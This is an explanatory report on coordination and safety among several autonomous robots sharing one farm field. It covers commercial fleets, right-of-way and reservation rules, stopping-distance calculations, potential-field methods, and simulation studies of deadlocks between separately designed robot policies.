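# Safety and ethics of several robots working in one agricultural field

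## What is a shared field, and which robots work in it?

A shared field is farmland in which several autonomous machines work at the same time. An autonomous machine follows its route, does its job and stops for obstacles without a driver, while a person supervises from the edge of the field, a vehicle or an office. The machines in one field form a fleet, even if they come from different makers. Fleet safety needs separate attention because machines that each work properly alone can still block one another, collide, or endanger the people working between them. It also raises the ethical questions of who bears the added risk and who is responsible for an accident in which every machine worked as its maker intended.

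Farmers have practical reasons to run several small machines instead of one big one. Andrew Bate, who co-founded the Australian maker SwarmFarm Robotics, told the Queensland Department of Primary Industries that conventional sprayers had become so heavy that their wheels damaged the soil. Lighter machines do less harm, but each covers less ground. A University of Vermont group that runs small weeding robots found that each works for 3 to 3.5 hours on a charge and takes about as long to recharge. One robot would not finish the weeding on most farms in time, so several have to work at once.

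### Kinds of machine

Tractors do the heaviest work. The American manufacturer John Deere sells a kit that lets its large tractors, which weigh about 18 tonnes, pull soil-loosening tillage tools with nobody in the cab. Sprayers are the most common driverless machines in the fleets described below. Some have wide booms for open grain fields, and others are narrow enough to drive between fruit trees. Weeding robots are usually smaller and kill weeds mechanically. Carriers move fruit, plants or supplies to and from the people who handle them. Carriers from the American company Burro can move up to about 230 kg at no more than 8 km/h.

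Fruit-picking robots are less established. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported on an Italian orchard where a one-tonne driverless vehicle already mows and sprays, and where the owner hopes to have robots harvesting by 2030. Drones survey and spray from the air, and share ground with the other machines mainly where they land and refill.

### What makes a field hard to share

A field has no lanes, signs or kerbs, and often very little room. The orchard sprayer that John Deere (2024) presented with its partner GUSS Automation works at a width of 2.5 to 5.8 metres, in rows 5.5 to 6.7 metres apart. With its booms out, it fills the row, so a second machine cannot pass and has to wait or back out. The headland is the strip at the end of the rows where machines turn and their paths cross. Most meetings between machines that keep to their own rows will happen there.

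The ground changes too. Slopes and mud affect how quickly a machine can stop, and rain can make an accurate map wrong overnight. Tom Coggan, a Queensland grain farmer who runs two SwarmFarm sprayers, had to redraw his maps of some paddocks after hollows filled with water, according to GRDC GroundCover's *Clocking up a week's work in just one day*.

Things in the air can also confuse a robot's sensors. In TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a John Deere manager gives the example of telling an animal in the machine's path from an object blowing across the field. Robots often stop when they don't need to. According to *From dust to trust* (2025), by the sensor supplier SICK, the Danish maker Agrointelli first fitted its field robot, Robotti, with optical sensors, but dust, rain, fog and passing birds all triggered false stops, and an operator had to restart the robot by hand each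 time. Agrointelli then switched to radar, which made false stops rarer. A false stop delays any robot, and in a shared field it also forces whatever is coming down the row behind to stop.

Wireless links are weak in many rural areas. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* covers an industry study in which the technology supplier Hexagon recommends machines that can process data on board and keep working safely when the connection drops. These abilities matter more for a fleet that depends on messages than for a single tractor.

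People and animals also enter these fields. Agrointelli has to account for dog walkers and wild animals in open fields. In vineyards and berry crops, people are meant to work near the robots. Burro's *Harvest Assist, Mowing, Spraying* assigns one carrier robot to a team of four to eight pickers, who walk around it all day.

### Fleets at work today

U.S. Sugar, which farms about 103,000 hectares in Florida, runs one of the better documented fleets. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reported its launch in May 2026, after 18 months of research and trials. Five driverless John Deere tractors prepare and cultivate land for sugarcane, working up to 24 hours a day, seven days a week, according to U.S. Sugar's *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar*. One operator in a central command station oversees several of them at once through Mobius,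 a fleet management program from the Utah company Autonomous Solutions. U.S. Sugar does not state in its announcement whether the five ever work in the same field.

The Coggans' fleet in Queensland is smaller, with two sprayers. Each has an 18-metre boom, drives at 8 to 9.5 km/h and can treat 350 hectares in 24 hours. In about 18 months, the two worked about 4,000 hours and covered 26,000 hectares. Tom Coggan spends five to ten hours a week on them, much of it filling tanks and checking that everything works. On one harvest day, he drove a combine for 18 hours while also responsible for both robots, which sprayed for 18 hours.

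At Petitti Family Farms, a plant grower in Ohio, robots work among staff and other vehicles. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that the company had ten of Burro's larger carriers, which tow up to 2.3 tonnes of plants, and planned to have 25 by the end of that year. Burro's chief executive said conditions there include mud, snow, ice, and foot and equipment traffic.

The total number of robots from each maker is much larger. The Queensland government counted more than 135 SwarmFarm robots in February 2025, and CommBank's *SwarmFarm's robots are putting regional Australia on the global agtech map* (2025) reported more than 250 that November. The Robot Report reported over 250 GUSS sprayers worldwide. One employee can monitor up to eight of these sprayers from a vehicle.

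These totals give little indication of how many machines share a field, however, because "fleet" in a sales text often means every machine a company has sold. For example, *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (Reichenberger, 2025) quotes John Deere's technology chief as saying that the number of farms using its driverless tillage "would round up to 100". One dealer had seven of these tractors running in autumn 2025, each with a different customer. When Deere introduced the system in 2022, it allowed one autonomous tractor in a field at a time, though the company told Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2022) that it intended later machines to plan their paths together.

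### What is learned and what is written

Machine learning has a narrower role in these machines than makers suggest when they advertise nearly all of them as running on artificial intelligence. Deere's tractor shows the division between the learned part and the rest most clearly, because the company's engineers and dealers have described it in detail.

People and ordinary software first produce the route. Someone drives along the field boundary with a satellite receiver, the farmer sets up the work and the turns, and planning software generates the lines. Satellite positioning then steers the tractor along them, as it has on Deere tractors with a driver aboard for some twenty years. John Deere (2025) added a ring of 16 cameras to this older path and turning software.

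The cameras feed a neural network, a program trained by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. An engineer at Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology explained the 2022 version in Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022). The company trained the network on more than 200 million image pairs from close to 20 states. The network sorts every pixel into one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects, or the tool behind the tractor. If something unknown appears within roughly ten metres, the tractor stops. According to John Deere's current product page, the system takes about 100 milliseconds to judge whether ground is safe to drive over.

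After the tractor stops, written rules again determine what it does. Tyler Zima, a product manager at the dealer RDO Equipment, described them to Kramer (2026) in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*. If dust caused the stop, the tractor restarts when the dust clears. If an object caused it, the tractor sends five pictures to people at Blue River, who decide whether it may drive around the object. If a person or another vehicle caused it, the tractor stays where it is until an operator comes back to the field. By that description, two of these tractors that met head-on would both stop, and neither would move again without human help. Engineers call this a deadlock, a state in which robots block one another and none can proceed.

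Mobius, the program U.S. Sugar uses, also uses rules to manage traffic. Autonomous Solutions Inc.'s *Mobius Command & Control Software* (2013) describes areas that vehicles may not enter or leave, alarms that change a vehicle's behaviour when a defined event occurs, and a scheduling tool that times vehicles to avoid collisions and bottlenecks. That brochure is old, but AsphaltPro's *Mobius Brings Machine Coordination to Autonomous Asphalt Job Sites* describes similar controls, including defined paths, speed limits and exclusion zones around workers, as the program's maker prepared it for a first construction site. Robotti follows a plan that the farmer makes in route software, according to Future Farming. SwarmFarm's sprayers drive paths that planning software lays out from the farmer's map.

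Burro's carriers are harder to classify. The company says they "learn" their surroundings and that a customer can "train" one robot and share the result with the rest. It also compares their routes to digital train tracks, which sounds more like recording a path than working out how to behave. The clearly learned part is again recognition, as the robots use AI to push through tall weeds but stop for real obstacles and people. Burro releases new software and AI models every two weeks, so recognition does not stay the same through a season.

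In the commercial fleets whose makers explain how they work, machine learning is mostly used to recognise what is in front of the machine. People and conventional programs decide the routes and, in fleets that have a set order, which machine moves first. None of these makers describes machines that learned by trial and error how to give way to each other. The evidence is mostly sales material and interviews, so a company could be using more learning than it advertises.

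### Two robots and one gap

The rest of this report uses one small example. Robots A and B leave adjacent rows from opposite sides, and both need the same gap in the headland. The gap is wide enough for only one robot, and a picker sometimes uses it too.

| Quantity | Value for each robot |
|---|---|
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.4 s |
| Braking on dry soil | 1 m/s² |
| Braking on wet soil | 0.5 m/s² |
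| Accuracy of its own position | 0.05 m |

The numbers are invented but close to those of real machines. A speed of 1.5 m/s is a brisk walk, slower than the Coggans' sprayers, which travel at 2.2 to 2.6 m/s. Robotti measures its position to within 0.02 m, somewhat more accurately than A and B do. The reaction time runs from when an obstacle comes into view to when the brakes take hold. A decision like the one Deere's network makes would take about a quarter of that time. Braking at 1 m/s² slows the robot by 1 m/s every second. On wet soil it slows at half that rate and takes twice as long to stop.

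The two robots need a way to settle which goes first, because they collide if both enter the gap and deadlock if each waits for the other.

### Who decides

In central coordination, one program, called the fleet controller, assigns tasks and routes to the robots and gives them permission to move. It would send A through and hold B back. It can take the whole field into account at once, but it needs a working link to every robot and the correct position of each one. A research project at Aarhus University in Denmark tracks a group of Robottis in a live digital model, which the fleet can use to plan new routes when one robot fails. If a robot's sensor readings differ too much from the model, the robot lowers its own level of autonomy.

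In decentralised coordination, A and B each decide what to do from what they sense and any messages they exchange, without a central program. Burro advertises that its carriers need no central command, and *Multi-Agent Coverage Planning for Agricultural Soil and Crop Monitoring* (Jogeshwar, Sevil and Haghshenas-Jaryani, 2026) presents a decentralised planning method for several farm robots. Losing the link to the farm office matters less with this approach, but the robots may make decisions that are each reasonable and still conflict.

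Mixed coordination divides the job between a shared system and the individual robots. In the Danish project, robots work at full performance while they share safety information and at reduced performance when each has only its own sensors, according to Aarhus University's *Key Contributions*. Researchers on a newer American project plan a similar split. One of them, Daehyeok Kim, told UT Austin that each robot would keep "its own reflexes" while all of them draw on one computer at the farm. At the gap, the shared computer would normally set the order, but each robot would still brake by itself if the picker stepped out.

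### Policies and learning

Whatever the arrangement, each robot needs a policy, which is a rule that turns what it observes into an action. Robot A might observe its own position, the distance to B and whether anyone is standing in the gap, and its actions might be to drive, slow down or wait. An engineer can write the policy by hand (for instance, "wait if B is closer to the gap than I am"), or a computer can learn it.

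Deere's network learned from images labelled with the right answers. That works for recognising a rock, but less well for deciding when to enter a gap, because the right answer depends on what happens next. Reinforcement learning suits such problems better. The designer chooses a reward, which is a numerical score for what happens, such as plus 10 when A reaches its next row, minus 1 for every second it waits, and minus 1,000 for touching anything. A then tries different actions many thousands of times, usually in simulation, and the training program adjusts the policy to raise the total score. The score includes only what the designer put into it. This one leaves out the picker's waiting time, so nothing in the training discourages A from making the picker wait for hours.

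The designer can train robots A and B separately or together. In independent learning, each robot learns from its own reward and treats the other as part of its surroundings. If they train together, the designer scores them as a pair. In both cases, the joint policy, meaning A's policy and B's taken together, determines what happens at the gap. A policy of waiting whenever another machine approaches may work well for A among human drivers, who will go first, but if B has the same policy, both robots will wait at the gap until someone moves them.

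## How do field robots divide the work and keep apart?

The easiest way to keep two robots from blocking a gap they both use is to assign them work that rarely takes them there at the same time. Where their paths still cross, a written rule can set which robot goes first, and the robots need enough room to stop if the rule fails. An engineer can read such a rule line by line to check what it does in each case, which is much harder with a learned policy. Researchers have tried most of these rules only in simulation, so there is little evidence from real farms.

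### Splitting the field

The simplest way to divide the work is to give each robot a fixed block of rows. In a field of 20 rows, robot A might take rows 1 to 10 and robot B rows 11 to 20, so they seldom use the same part of the headland. But with fixed blocks, neither robot takes over if the other breaks down. If each row takes six minutes and A fails halfway along row 5, B finishes its own ten rows after an hour and then stops, leaving five and a half of A's rows undone.

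A planner can avoid this by letting the robots claim rows as they go. Jogeshwar and colleagues tested their decentralised planner in a simulated farm laid out as a grid. Each robot heads for nearby uncovered cells in a free column, and a robot that runs out of work helps the others. The robots covered the whole grid faster on average than robots with fixed columns, and the team recovered when one robot failed.

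In the example, B would take over rows 6 to 10 and finish them in another 30 minutes. The fleet controller has to pass on A's remaining work but keep row 5, where A broke down, closed until someone has towed A away. If the controller reopens row 5 with the others, it sends B towards A.

Fleets can also divide the work by job. *Robótica cooperativa para control inteligente de plagas en viñedos*, by Ribeiro, Bengochea-Guevara and colleagues, describes four robots that did this in a commercial vineyard in Spain. Two inspection robots, converted from small Renault electric cars, drove along the rows at 3 km/h and photographed the grapes. They sent the photos over the mobile network to a mission program in the cloud, where a neural network checked them for grey mould. The program converted each detection to a point on the map and sent it to one of two spraying robots.

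The network found 95% of the infections a human expert found on the same rows, but close to 30% of its detections were false. The sprayers stopped and sprayed at the points they received, which the team confirmed with coloured bands tied there. A false detection wastes spray and, in a shared field, sends a machine down a row where it has no work. The team measured coverage, detection and spraying, so the trial is weak evidence on how well four robots keep out of each other's way. Ribeiro and colleagues left replanning during a mission to future work.

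### Reserving rows and lanes

Robots that share rows or lanes can reserve them. A robot reserves a row before it enters, and the others plan around that row until it leaves.

*Crop Spirals* (Lakshan, Lanojithan et al., 2025) redesigns the field to make such rules simple. It replaces the parallel rows with one long square spiral and runs a straight track, called a tramline, through the centre. Every lane of the spiral is one-way, and robots can change lanes only by using the tramline, so two robots never meet head-on among the crops. The remaining conflicts occur on the tramline. The software also locks a lane while a robot works in it. Once a robot claims a target, such as a plant to inspect, the software removes it from the other robots' list.

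A yield rule covers the tramline. At each time step, the software predicts where the centre of every robot will be one step later. It then checks each pair of robots that are on the tramline or about to enter it:

‖p_A(t+1) − p_B(t+1)‖ < 2r

Here p is a robot's predicted position and r is its safety radius. If two robots' predicted centres are less than 2r apart, the robot with the longer remaining route pauses for a fixed time. If both routes are equally long, their robot numbers determine which one pauses. Without this tie-break, both robots could pause or both could carry on.

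Under this rule, A would pause at the headland gap if it had 40 metres left to drive and B had 25. Stopping only one robot is enough when their paths cross, but if they meet head-on in a passage with room for one, B would keep driving towards A while A waits.

Lakshan and colleagues compared two ways of assigning targets to three robots in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In the "greedy" version, each robot takes the nearest free target. In the other, a central program assigns targets using the Hungarian method, a standard procedure for finding the best overall match between robots and targets. The greedy robots finished 33 to 37% sooner. With 21 targets, they took 42.8 seconds, compared with 66.4 seconds for the centrally assigned robots. This is probably because a greedy robot takes a new target as soon as it finishes the last one, while the central program assigns targets in batches.

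Adding robots saved time only up to a point. Going from two robots to three cut the time for 21 targets from 86 seconds to 43. That is more than one extra robot should save, so something particular to the simulation may have contributed. A fourth robot saved little more time, and it sometimes slowed the team down when there were few targets. All of these figures come from simulation. To use the method, a farmer would first have to plant in a spiral.

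Xu, Xing and colleagues (2024) kept the usual straight rows in *Multi-robot collision avoidance method in sweet potato fields*. Each robot calculates a map of the field from the two ends of one row and the spacing between rows. While working, it broadcasts an "itinerary table" listing its number, priority, position, direction, target, current row and previous row. Each robot compares the tables it receives with its own and follows a fixed rule for each kind of conflict.

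| Where two robots meet | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Same row, opposite directions, one robot already inside | The robot outside moves that row to the end of its route, whatever its priority |
| Same row, opposite directions, both about to enter | The robot with lower priority moves that row to the end of its route |
| Same row, same direction | The robot behind stops at a safe distance while the one in front sprays |
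| Headland, same direction | The robot behind waits while the one in front turns |
| Headland, opposite directions | The robot with lower priority shifts its path to one side |

The first rule ignores priority because a robot inside a row has no room to turn, so only the one outside can easily change its plan. Moving the row to the end of the second robot's route works well if the first robot will soon leave. If the first robot has broken down, the second will find the row still blocked when it returns.

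Xu and colleagues tested four spraying robots in a 20-row field in Gazebo, a robot simulator. They ran ten trials each with 15, 25, 35 and 45 diseased plants to spray. The four robots finished 41 to 58% sooner than one robot, so they worked only about 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast. The team had divided the plants among the robots at random, so several robots often had to drive the same row. Dividing the plants by row would probably have reduced both conflicts and driving.

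Xu and colleagues also compared their rules with RVO and ORCA, two standard methods in which each robot repeatedly chooses a speed and direction that will avoid a collision if the other robot does its share. With 45 plants, the new rules were 17% faster than RVO and 9.5% faster than ORCA. Part of the difference may come from a rule the researchers added to both standard methods, which don't suit a row with no room to swerve. The added rule made the lower-priority robot wait until the other had finished.

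The method needs no cameras, radar or laser scanners, which makes the robots cheap. However, they cannot detect anything that does not broadcast a table, including the picker and any robot whose radio has failed. A robot that works near people would also need its own sensors.

Reservations can also cause deadlocks. If robot A has reserved row 5 and is waiting for the gap, while robot B has reserved the gap and is waiting for row 5, neither will ever move, even though both are following the rules. One remedy is to make each robot reserve the row and the gap together before it sets off. The gap then stays empty for longer than necessary, but no robot can hold one part of its path while waiting for the rest.

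### How much room is enough?

Rules about who goes first are no help if the robots cannot stop in time. The distance a robot needs to stop is

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, τ its reaction time and a its braking. The first part is the ground it covers before the brakes take hold, and the second part is the ground it covers while braking. At 1.5 m/s with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, A travels 0.6 m before it starts to slow down. On dry soil it needs another 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m to stop, or 1.725 m in all. On wet soil the braking part doubles to 2.25 m, and the total is 2.85 m.

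If robots A and B drive straight at each other, each needs its own stopping distance. Each may be 0.05 m closer than its reported position, which adds 0.1 m in total. The separation distance is therefore 3.55 m on dry soil and 5.80 m on wet soil. Keeping the dry-soil distance after rain will let the robots come more than two metres too close.

| Gap needed between A and B, head-on | Dry soil | Wet soil |
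|---|---|---|
| Stopping distances only | 3.45 m | 5.70 m |
| With position error | 3.55 m | 5.80 m |
| With position error and an order to stop that arrives 0.5 s late | 5.05 m | 7.30 m |

The last line of the table applies when the robots brake on an order from the fleet controller. If the controller repeats the order every half second and the first one gets lost, each robot drives another 0.75 m before the second arrives, so the gap has to be 1.5 m longer. Each further lost order adds 1.5 m. Old position reports cause a similar problem. If B's last report is half a second old, B may be 0.75 m closer to A than the report indicates.

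Speed greatly affects the separation distance because braking distance increases with the square of speed. If both robots slow to 0.75 m/s before they reach the headland, the separation distance on wet soil drops from 5.80 m to about 1.83 m. A low speed limit in the headland is therefore one of the cheapest safety measures a farmer can take.

*Experimental Comparative Analysis of Centralized vs. Decentralized Coordination of Aerial–Ground Robotic Teams* (Katikaridis, Benos and colleagues, 2025) reports how often messages between robots were lost in 120 field trials. In each trial, a drone looked for a worker in a coloured hat and sent the worker's position and hat colour to a ground robot, which responded according to the colour. When the messages went through a central farm management system, 97% arrived, both in an empty field and in an almond orchard. Over a direct radio link, messages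 arrived faster, but only 83% got through in the empty field and 70% in the orchard.

If each loss were independent of the last, the direct link in the orchard would lose two messages in a row 9% of the time and three in a row 2.7% of the time. Runs of lost messages could be more common, since a tree that blocks one message may well block the next. The central system used the 4G mobile network and the direct link used a low-bandwidth 433 MHz radio, so the trials do not prove that central coordination is itself more reliable. On a farm with poor mobile coverage, the direct link could be more reliable.

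No fixed margin is large enough if a robot can go without messages indefinitely. A safer design gives each robot permission to move for a short time only. If that time is one second, a robot that receives no new permission within the second brakes by itself. In the worst case, each robot then drives 1.5 m further than it would have if a stop order had arrived promptly. The separation distance becomes 6.55 m on dry soil and 8.80 m on wet soil, however many messages are lost. However, a poor link will stop the robots often.

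### An orchard mapped from the air

*Proactive Path Planning Using Centralized UAV-UGV Coordination in Semi-Structured Agricultural Environments* (Katikaridis, Benos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a drone checked the rows of a walnut orchard before a ground robot set off, to keep the robot from meeting workers or vehicles. A neural network on the drone detected them, and the farm management system marked a closed zone around each one and planned a route through the remaining rows. The ground robot also had a laser scanner to detect and drive around anything the drone missed.

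The positions from the drone were off by 0.45 m on average and by 0.88 m at worst, so the team made the closed zones larger. If the server does not respond after a few attempts, the ground robot does not start. Once the robot has a route, it no longer needs its connection to the server.

The team ran 30 trials in the real orchard, with different numbers of workers and vehicles. The ground robot finished every job safely, but the researchers counted four trials as only partly successful because the drone had missed workers in the afternoon shadows. The ground robot used extra time and energy when it had to drive around obstacles that were not on the map.

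Besides the shadows, timing is a weakness of relying on the map alone. The drone flies home when the ground robot sets off, so the closed zones mark where people were standing before the job began. A picker who then walks into the next row is not on the map, and only the laser scanner can prevent an accident. The trials also used one ground robot, so they did not test what happens when two robots try to enter the same row. The researchers did not compare the system with a robot that used only its scanner, so they did not measure how much time the drone saves.

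### Potential fields

Reservations suit rows and lanes, where a robot has few possible routes. On more open ground, engineers often use potential fields, which treat the robot like a ball rolling across a landscape where its goal is the bottom of a valley and every obstacle is a hill.

Singh and Chandra (2025), in *FACA*, give the standard formulas. For a robot at position s with a goal at g, the height of the valley is

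U_goal = ½ k₁ ‖g − s‖²

and an obstacle at distance d adds a hill of height

U_obstacle = ½ k₂ (1/d − 1/σ)²

where σ is the safety distance, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the goal pulls and the obstacle pushes. The robot moves in whichever direction the total falls fastest. It needs little computing power to do this and can respond at once when something moves.

However, the pull and push can cancel out. Suppose A and B face each other in the gap, and each has a goal 3 m beyond the midpoint between them. Let k₁ = 1, k₂ = 64 and σ = 4 m. When the robots are 2 m apart, A is 4 m from its goal, which pulls it forward with a force of 4. B pushes it back with a force of 64 × (1/2 − 1/4) / 2² = 4. The same holds for B, so both robots stop. Engineers call such a point a local minimum, because every small step from it leads uphill even though the goal lies further on.

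A robot that reaches this point at speed will overshoot it and may rock back and forth before it settles. On open ground, a small sideways error usually frees the two robots, because each pushes the other further off the line until they pass. In a narrow passage, the posts or trees on both sides push them back to the middle.

In *A Decentralized Guaranteed Collision Avoidance Control Framework for Multi-Vehicle Systems*, Rodríguez-Seda proved that robots using one version of this method never collide. The proof adds up the energy of all the robots, including the energy stored in the pushes between them, and shows that the total cannot grow. Two robots would need infinite energy to reach the minimum safe distance, so they never get that close. The proof holds if the robots start far enough apart and everything around them either follows the same rule or stands still, but a walking picker does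 neither. It also assumes that the robots respond exactly to every command, which real wheels on wet soil do not.

The same proof does not guarantee that the robots reach their goals, since it still holds when two robots are deadlocked. Rodríguez-Seda traces many deadlocks to symmetry, as in the example of A and B. To break the symmetry, the software gives a stuck robot a temporary goal to one side, at a right angle to the push, and restores the real goal after a set time. In a simulation, four vehicles used this method to get through a narrow corridor without a collision or a deadlock.

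The simulated vehicles were 2 m long and 1 m wide, and the method took their shape into account. Many potential field methods instead treat every vehicle as a circle. Circles large enough to contain these vehicles would have to keep their centres 2.24 m apart, although the vehicles can pass side by side with their centres little more than 1 m apart. Software that used circles would therefore rule out passages that the machines could safely use.

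### Priorities that change

Singh and Chandra break the symmetry by rotating the push between robots by 90 degrees, so the robots steer around each other as if on a roundabout instead of pushing each other straight back. The robot with the lower priority gets the stronger push and makes the larger detour.

The priorities can change along the way. When two robots are about to come too close, each uses a large language model to exchange messages in ordinary English about how urgent its task is, until they agree on an order. The robots arrived in the order of their latest priorities in all 100 simulated runs with the language model, and in none without it.

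In a test with eight robots and one small gap, ordinary potential fields caused a traffic jam, and the robots took 12.4 seconds on average to reach their goals. They took 3.1 seconds with the roundabout method and 3.0 seconds when the language model was removed from it. The speed at the gap therefore comes from the turned push, and the language model only affects the order.

These results do not carry over easily to a field. The simulated robots had no width and came within about 0.25 m of each other. They also crossed a circle 100 m wide in about three seconds, which implies a speed of more than 30 m/s, roughly 20 times that of A and B.

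Changing priorities also adds the risk that only one robot learns of the change. Suppose the fleet controller transfers priority from robot A to robot B. If only B receives the message, both robots enter the gap, and if only A receives it, both wait. A robot should therefore act on a new priority only after the other has confirmed it, and both should stop if no confirmation arrives.

### Robots that never settle

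Sometimes robots have to stay a set distance apart while they move, for example when they drive side by side across a field. Each robot measures the distance to its neighbours and corrects its own position. The usual rule is a kind of potential field, a function whose value rises with the error in the distance, and each robot moves in the direction that lowers it.

The rule fails when two robots measure the distance between them differently. Suppose robot A's sensor reads slightly too short and robot B's is correct. A backs away because B seems too close, and B follows because A is now too far away. The pair drifts across the field, although each robot is correcting its position as it should. In *We don't need experiments*, an article from the University of Groningen, Vlek (2026) calls this a "perpetual dance".

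In *Controlling rigid formations of mobile agents under inconsistent measurements*, Garcia de Marina, Cao and Jayawardhana (2016) worked out how to stop robots in a formation from circling when their sensors disagree. One robot in each pair runs an estimator, a small program that calculates the disagreement between the two sensors and corrects for it. The researchers tested this with four small wheeled robots on an area of 2.6 by 2 metres. With a typical sensor error of about 6 mm, the robots were still circling after 100 seconds without the estimator, but had practically stopped within 20 seconds with it.

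Bayu Jayawardhana, one of the three researchers, told Vlek that the group had proved the solution always leads to a stable formation. The published proof applies only when the robots start close to the right formation and the disagreement is constant or varies in regular waves of known frequency. In the laboratory test, an overhead camera and a computer worked out the positions and sent the commands, so the robots did not depend on their own sensors.

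The proof also assumes that all the robots have the same type of sensor, which often won't be true in a field with machines from several makers. *Scaling up the formation of agents with heterogeneous sensing* (2023) extends the theory to groups in which some robots measure distance and others only direction. FARMLAB, a Groningen project, is working on the problem for drones and ground robots that monitor crops together. It received a €2 million grant in January 2026 (University of Groningen, *Success for Saeed Ahmed and Bayu Jayawardhana*, 2026) and is still at an early stage.

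### When the team grows

Rules that work for two robots may fail for eight, because the number of pairs that could collide rises from one to 28. In *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination*, Gonzales, Oh and Moore (2025) simulated teams of two to eight small robots, with 50 trials for each team size. The robots started on a circle 6 m across, and each had to reach the opposite point, so they all headed for the centre at once.

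In one version, each robot planned a single path and shared it with the others. The share of trials without a collision fell sharply as the team grew. Each robot planned around the paths the others had sent in the previous round, which might since have changed. In the second version, each robot offered two different paths, and a central program chose the best combination. Every trial with four robots succeeded, and the success rate stayed high with five but fell with larger teams. Even so, eight robots with two paths each succeeded more often than three robots with one path each.

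The researchers repeated the three-robot test with a real one-tenth-scale car and two virtual robots. The car avoided a collision in one of ten trials with a single path and in eight of ten with two paths. The laboratory test had no crops, mud or people. A circle of robots all aiming for the centre is harder than most situations in a field, where meetings are more spread out.

The second version needs much more computation as robots are added, because the central program checks every possible combination of paths. Eight robots with two paths each have 256 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. A farm with a large fleet can reduce the number of combinations by letting only a few robots into the same headland at a time.

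## Why can policies that work alone fail together?

The rules in the previous section cover how each robot should respond to the others. A maker that develops a policy with one robot in an empty field omits these rules. The robot can pass every test and still block the headland on its first day with a second machine, even if neither is faulty.

### From one specification to several

A specification defines acceptable behaviour. A farmer has a global specification for the whole fleet, such as "both robots reach their next rows within two minutes and touch nothing". Each maker works from a local version for its own machine, such as "the robot reaches its next row within two minutes and touches nothing". Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, formally describe the problems that can arise when local specifications stand in for the global one.

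They write the joint policy of n robots as

π = π₁ ⊗ π₂ ⊗ … ⊗ πₙ

where π₁ is the policy of the first robot and ⊗ means running the policies together. A specification is a yes-or-no test. Let F* be the global test and F₁ to Fₙ the local ones. Unintended collective behaviour occurs when

F₁(π₁) ∧ F₂(π₂) ∧ … ∧ Fₙ(πₙ) is true, but F*(π) is false.

The sign ∧ means "and", so the formula describes a case where every robot meets its local specification and the fleet breaks the global one. Altmann and colleagues call this emergence. Their broadest definition covers any mismatch between local and global success, including the lucky case where a fleet finishes on time even though one robot has failed.

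Each local test covers one policy by itself. Robot A passes when it is tested alone. If its maker tested it at the gap with robot B present, a deadlock would show up as A failing to reach its row.

Altmann and colleagues trace these failures to two approximations. Designers make the first when they split the global specification into local ones, and the second when they build a policy that meets its local specification only most of the time or under certain conditions. The second occurs in all software, but the first remains even if every robot does exactly what its own specification requires.

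Some requirements, such as "never two robots in the gap", get lost in the split because they concern A and B together. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds such requirements separately. Its global specification combines one part for each robot with rules about order (one robot must inspect an area before another enters) and number (how many robots may do something at the same time). For the gap, it could require that A and B each eventually get through and that the gap never holds two robots. This rules out both the collision and a permanent deadlock.

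A central planner then chooses an order that satisfies all the parts, and learned policies carry out the individual steps. Guo and colleagues tested this in simulated navigation tasks. Automatically splitting a specification for the whole system into one for each robot is still difficult. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for training robots from specifications, reports that it is unclear how to do this for two of the methods.

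### A chase and a blocked doorway

Altmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two small grid worlds, each with two robots that move one cell at a time. A robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching a target. It observes its own position and that of its nearest target, but not the other robot. The researchers prepared the robots separately and then ran them together, as might happen with machines from different makers. Some robots were planners, which calculate a low-penalty route from a map of step penalties, and the others were trained by reinforcement learning.

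In the first world, the robots collect five coins on a quarter circle. The left robot starts equally far from a coin above it and a coin to its lower right. If it chooses the lower one, the other robot, which is four steps closer, gets there first. The same thing happens at each coin that follows, so the left robot trails the other along the whole arc and never collects a coin, while the other takes 20 steps to collect all five. On a farm, this would be a weeder that uses its battery driving behind another weeder. Both kinds of robot showed the problem in 15 of 20 random layouts with 2 to 12 coins.

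The researchers repaired the planners by changing the reward so that the penalty for a step varied gradually across the grid. This broke the tie and sent the left robot upwards. For the learners, they changed the observation so that a coin counted as further away if the other robot was standing on the path to it. The left robot then took two coins and the other took three. Over the 20 layouts, the repairs saved at least four steps on average.

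The second world resembles the headland gap. Two rooms share a doorway one cell wide, and each robot has to reach a target in the other's room. Both start at the same distance from the doorway, so they arrive together and neither can pass. The run ends after 30 steps with neither target reached.

Altmann and colleagues fixed the learners' failure by giving the left robot an extra target in a corner. The detour added two steps to its route, and the robots reached both targets in 13 steps on average. For the planners, the researchers changed the step penalties so that the right robot took a longer route, and the pair needed 16.8 steps on average.

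These repairs depend on a designer who has already seen the failure and knows the layout. The coin repair can also come too late if the two paths meet only just before the coin. Training was unreliable too. One of ten runs with the coins failed to converge on a usable policy, and the researchers left it out of the results, while four of the first ten runs with the doorway failed.

The grid worlds have only two robots, which cannot see each other, and no mud, braking distances or people. They prove that separately built policies can fail in this way, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would happen on a farm.

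Later simulations suggest that robots can still fail together when each takes account of the positions and speeds of those nearby. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy of this kind to send robots through a doorway 1.5 m wide. All the robots got through without a collision in 15.6% of runs with four robots, 48.0% with six and 39.3% with eight. In a corridor 5 m long, four robots succeeded in 8.8% of runs, and six or eight never did. The robots tended to stop in front of the doorway, each giving way to the others.

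Wang and colleagues then added a program that detects a standstill and plans a passing order for the robots involved. Success rose to between 95 and 100%. The exact figures call for some caution because the researchers report 100 runs for each setting, which cannot produce a rate of 15.63%. The improvement is so large that a few missing runs would probably not change the conclusion.

### The gap as a game

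In the doorway world, both robots faced the same situation and did the same thing. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why training each robot to do its best may not fix this.

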